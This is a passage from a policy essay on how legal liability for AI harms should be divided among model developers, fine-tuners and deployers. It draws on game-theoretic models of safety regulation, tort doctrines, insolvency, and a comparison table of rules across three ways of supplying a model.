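
developer's profit = *s*/2 − *u*²

specialist's profit = *s*/2 − (*s* − *u*)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Each earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is below the level it had already reached. The developer can then stop investing. The specialist has to raise safety from 0 to 0.49 by itself, and it does so because it still makes a profit of about 0.005. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the final product is slightly less safe than before.

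A weaker minimum can do more damage. When the companies split revenue equally, the formulas give the same result for any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5. If the regulator requires 0.38, the final product reaches only 0.38, about a quarter less than with no rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a minimum exists in every game of this simple kind, as long as both companies receive part of the revenue.

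Rules for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than either earned without regulation. Both would have liked to promise this much from the start, and regulation makes that promise credible. Without rules, the specialist would have had a reason to break the promise once the developer had invested.

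Backfiring also occurred in more complicated simulations. In one, a developer supplied three specialists, and companies chose how much to invest in both performance and safety. A safety minimum for the specialists alone made the product less safe in two of the three markets.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer describes the limits of the work. The model doesn't measure any existing law, and it doesn't show whether governments should use liability, audits or taxes. It also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. If customers care only about performance, a developer may already be investing very little in safety, leaving less for a weak rule to reduce.

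Strict liability differs from a safety minimum because the deployer pays for every remaining accident and so has a reason to exceed any official standard. Negligence law with a low standard of care is much closer to the minimum in the model. A records rule that accepts a trivial test as proof of care is also much closer to that minimum, though it would at least apply to both companies.

### The case for the developer

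The argument for making the base model developer pay first is that one fix to the model can protect every product built on it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, which the model's developer can do more reliably than hundreds of application companies building overlapping safeguards. Large developers can also usually afford to pay.

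The App Association, a trade group for small application companies, proposes to assign responsibility according to what each company knows and how well it can reduce the risk, without naming a single responsible party. Its members have an interest in this rule because they often know the least about the model, so some of their liability would move to companies upstream. They would still be responsible for their own prompts and choice of customers.

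De Chiara and colleagues find that the advantage of developer liability grows over time. Once the basic technology is accurate enough, an operator has little reason to double-check its advice. Making the operator liable then achieves little, but making the developer liable still encourages further improvement.

For less accurate systems, developer liability can make operators careless. Under the invented numbers behind one of the paper's illustrations, a liable operator double-checks favourable advice if the AI is reliable between about 14 and 89 percent of the time, while an operator who can pass the loss to the developer never checks. A real clinic might be similarly tempted not to employ a nurse to read the messages if it expects its supplier to pay for missed emergencies.

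Careful operators can also weaken the developer's incentive to improve accuracy, which can leave the AI less accurate. In the model, the developer's gain from a small improvement in accuracy is proportional to 1 − *m*, where *m* is the chance that an operator's check catches an unreliable answer. If checks catch 80 percent of unreliable answers, the developer gains only a fifth as much from the improvement as it would if nobody checked.

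The paper also tests a compromise that makes the operator liable if it didn't double-check the advice and the developer liable if it did. Operators then check more than is worthwhile, partly to shift liability to the developer. The records rule could similarly lead companies to run tests mainly to have something to show a court. But it doesn't let a careful company pass its whole share to another careful company, so companies gain less from testing for show.

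Neither rule suits a chain in which the right precautions keep changing. *Regulating AI Agents* also notes that a developer can't anticipate every risk that arises when others connect its model to particular tools. The developer of the clinic's model couldn't have tested the receptionists' messages together with the line "Do not give medical advice", because neither existed when it released the model.

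### Dividing the loss among several companies

Under joint and several liability, which the EU's new product rules generally allow, the patient doesn't have to choose which company to sue. This is the best rule for her, since she didn't arrange the chain. It also makes the companies care whether their partners are solvent.

Compensating the patient in full doesn't settle which company should bear the loss. If courts split the loss equally between the two companies in the example, neither will take the precaution, however quickly the patient is paid. The records rule fits at the stage where the companies seek contributions from each other, when courts can use the records to decide which one ultimately pays.

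Hilbert (2026) proposes a method for dividing liability in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*. Hilbert separates an AI system into layers, from the goal used in training to a company's duty to monitor the finished product, and examines what people intended at each. A model's developer is like the maker of a die, who chooses the odds of each number but not the result of any throw. The developer is responsible for the odds to the extent that it knew or should have known about the dangerous numbers. The deployer is responsible for who gets to play and what warnings they receive.

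Hilbert would divide fault in proportion to these contributions and use joint and several liability where nobody can separate them. One of the models for the AI supply chain is the American Superfund law on polluted land, which requires each polluter to show that it should pay less. When a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, Hilbert would also have courts presume the system defective unless the company proves that it took adequate care and had no reasonable safer design.

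Under this scheme, counting what a company should have known helps keep companies from avoiding liability by choosing not to look. But a court can't calculate each company's share of liability from its intentions. Most of the added failures in the clinic's first replays needed both the fine-tuning and the prompt, and neither company intended that combination. A court would still need a convention for dividing those failures between the companies.

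#### Control of a layer

Blycha and colleagues favour holding each company liable for the layer it controls. This appeals to engineers because the company that controls a layer can usually fix it. The researchers have an interest in clear lines of control because they are proposing a system that would register every AI agent and tie it to a responsible person or company. They argue that without such a system, strict liability would be so hard to manage and insure that it could discourage the use of AI agents.

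Basing liability on which company controls the faulty part works in simple cases. If a host serves a damaged copy of the model, the host should pay. But this rule doesn't settle who is liable when each company's part works tolerably by itself and the parts fail together, and it may encourage companies to test only their own part. To cover such failures, the rule would have to make companies responsible for foreseeable combinations, which would bring it close to a rule that holds them liable for problems they should have looked for.

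#### Lessons from component suppliers

Courts have long dealt with similar disputes over switches, chemicals and machine parts. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws on that body of law and suggests that courts consider each company's expertise, at what stage safety measures would be most efficient, the context in which a system is deployed, whether a supplier should have foreseen particular uses and risks, and how much each company contributed to the harm.

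These factors would let a court treat a developer that helped design a toy differently from one that sold the toymaker anonymous access. But they can favor holding different companies liable. In the clinic's case, the developer probably has the most expertise in language models, the deployer knows most about the context, and the fine-tuner could have added emergency examples most cheaply. Reasonable judges could weigh these facts differently, so it is hard for a company to know beforehand what it must do. A published list of required tests and records would give companies more guidance, and courts could use the factors for unusual cases.

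### Objections to a duty to look

If developers are liable for whatever they could have discovered, cautious ones may read more private conversations, including those between patients and clinics or between lawyers and clients.

The law should therefore require a company to make sure that evidence exists, but not always to read it. A developer can ask a new customer whether its product is for children, and test the model on emergencies, without opening anyone's messages. It can also rely on the deployer to store those messages under the privacy safeguards described earlier. Some loss of privacy will remain, because a court can't examine a failed conversation that nobody kept. A patient might reasonably ask for a conversation to be deleted, and courts shouldn't punish a company for honouring that request if it kept its settings and test results.

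#### Developers who publish their weights

A developer that publishes its weights can't see how others use them. Holding it liable for every later use would discourage open release, and with it much of the independent research that shows how these models fail. Hilbert suggests that clear warnings could move responsibility from the developer of an open model to the companies and people who use it.

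The duty to look for failures should cover only those that were visible before release and those that people later report. A commercial developer can test how well its safety training survives ordinary fine-tuning, publish the results and keep the exact files it released, but it can't know what prompt a clinic in another country will write. If it skipped the tests, it shouldn't be able to use as a defense that it couldn't see failures after publishing the model, because it chose to publish. A student who releases a model as a hobby has fewer resources and makes no money from it, so a court should expect much less of them.

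#### Small firms

Keeping records has a fixed cost, which is a greater burden for small firms. If a product had a tenth of the expected harm in the two-company example, and its precautions also cost a tenth as much, the second precaution would bring society a net gain of only 0.1. If records still cost each company 0.25, their total cost of 0.5 would be five times that gain.

A small firm doesn't need to build its own system, though, because a host could keep version records for all its customers and include the cost in its price. Lawmakers could also set lighter requirements for products that do little damage when they fail. Size alone would be a bad basis for an exemption, because a three-person firm can sell a medical assistant to a hundred clinics.

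#### Companies that can't pay

Liability gives a company little incentive to be careful if it would go bankrupt before paying. Suppose the deployer in the example has assets of 50. If it takes the precaution and keeps records, its expected cost is 4.25. If it does neither, it faces a 7 percent chance of losing its 50, an expected cost of 3.5. Being careless therefore costs it less, as it would any company with assets below about 61.

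If the careful developer must cover whatever the deployer can't pay, its expected cost is 5.75 with a careless deployer and 4.25 with a careful one. The developer would gain 1.5 if the deployer took care, and the deployer needs only 0.75 to make care worthwhile, so the developer could offer a discount to deployers who run the tests and keep the records. De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier work by Hay and Spier that also supports making manufacturers liable for losses that users of their products can't cover.

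This wouldn't help when the developer is poor too, or when it doesn't know its customer. Compulsory insurance would work better in those cases, and an insurer would have its own reasons to ask about tests. Hilbert also describes funds that compensate people without resolving every question of cause. The American vaccine fund, for instance, settles about 60 percent of the claims it pays, without an official conclusion that a vaccine was to blame. A fund would get money to the patient sooner, but a flat contribution from every company would do little to reward the careful ones.

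### Three ways of supplying the model

The rules lead to different results depending on how the deployer obtained the model. In the table, the deployer either writes a prompt for a model on the developer's servers, fine-tunes a model there, or downloads the weights and does everything itself.

| Rule | Prompted hosted model | Hosted fine-tune | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer first | Deployer pays, even for faulty weights | Deployer pays for weights it can't inspect | Deployer pays, and could have tested the weights |
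| Developer first | Developer pays, even for a reckless prompt | Developer pays, even for the customer's bad data | Developer pays for changes it never saw |
| Joint and several, with recourse | Patient collects from any liable company | Same | Same, but the developer may be hard to sue |
| Control of a layer | Deployer answers for the prompt, developer for the weights | Both shaped the same weights | Developer answers only for the original weights |
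| Component-supplier factors | Mostly the deployer, unless the developer knew of the danger | Both, since the developer took part | Mostly the deployer |
| Could-see rule | Whoever had evidence of the fault | Same | Usually the deployer, if anyone |
| Should-have-looked rule | Deployer tests the use, developer asks about it | Both test the finished model | Developer tests before release, deployer afterwards |
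| Records rule | Each proves care in its own part | Developer also documents the training | Deployer proves most of it |

With a prompted model, the deployer should have to hand over its prompt, its tests and its record of the conversation. The developer should have to hand over the version it served, its safety tests and whatever it asked the customer at sign-up. If a toymaker had lied at sign-up about selling to children, the developer's record of that answer would be a good defence. If the developer had never asked, it would have a harder time explaining why it didn't know that children would use the product.

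The hosted fine-tune is the worst case for a deployer-first rule, because the developer controls both the training method and the resulting weights. The customer should have to keep its data and show that it tested the finished model on realistic requests. The developer should record the settings and keep the weights long enough for a replay, because no one else can.

When the weights are downloaded, more responsibility shifts to the deployer, which can keep both the original and fine-tuned models and run the replays itself. The original developer should answer for what it could have tested before publication, but it can't produce logs from machines it never controlled. A deployer that deletes the original weights after fine-tuning may lose the best evidence in its own favour.
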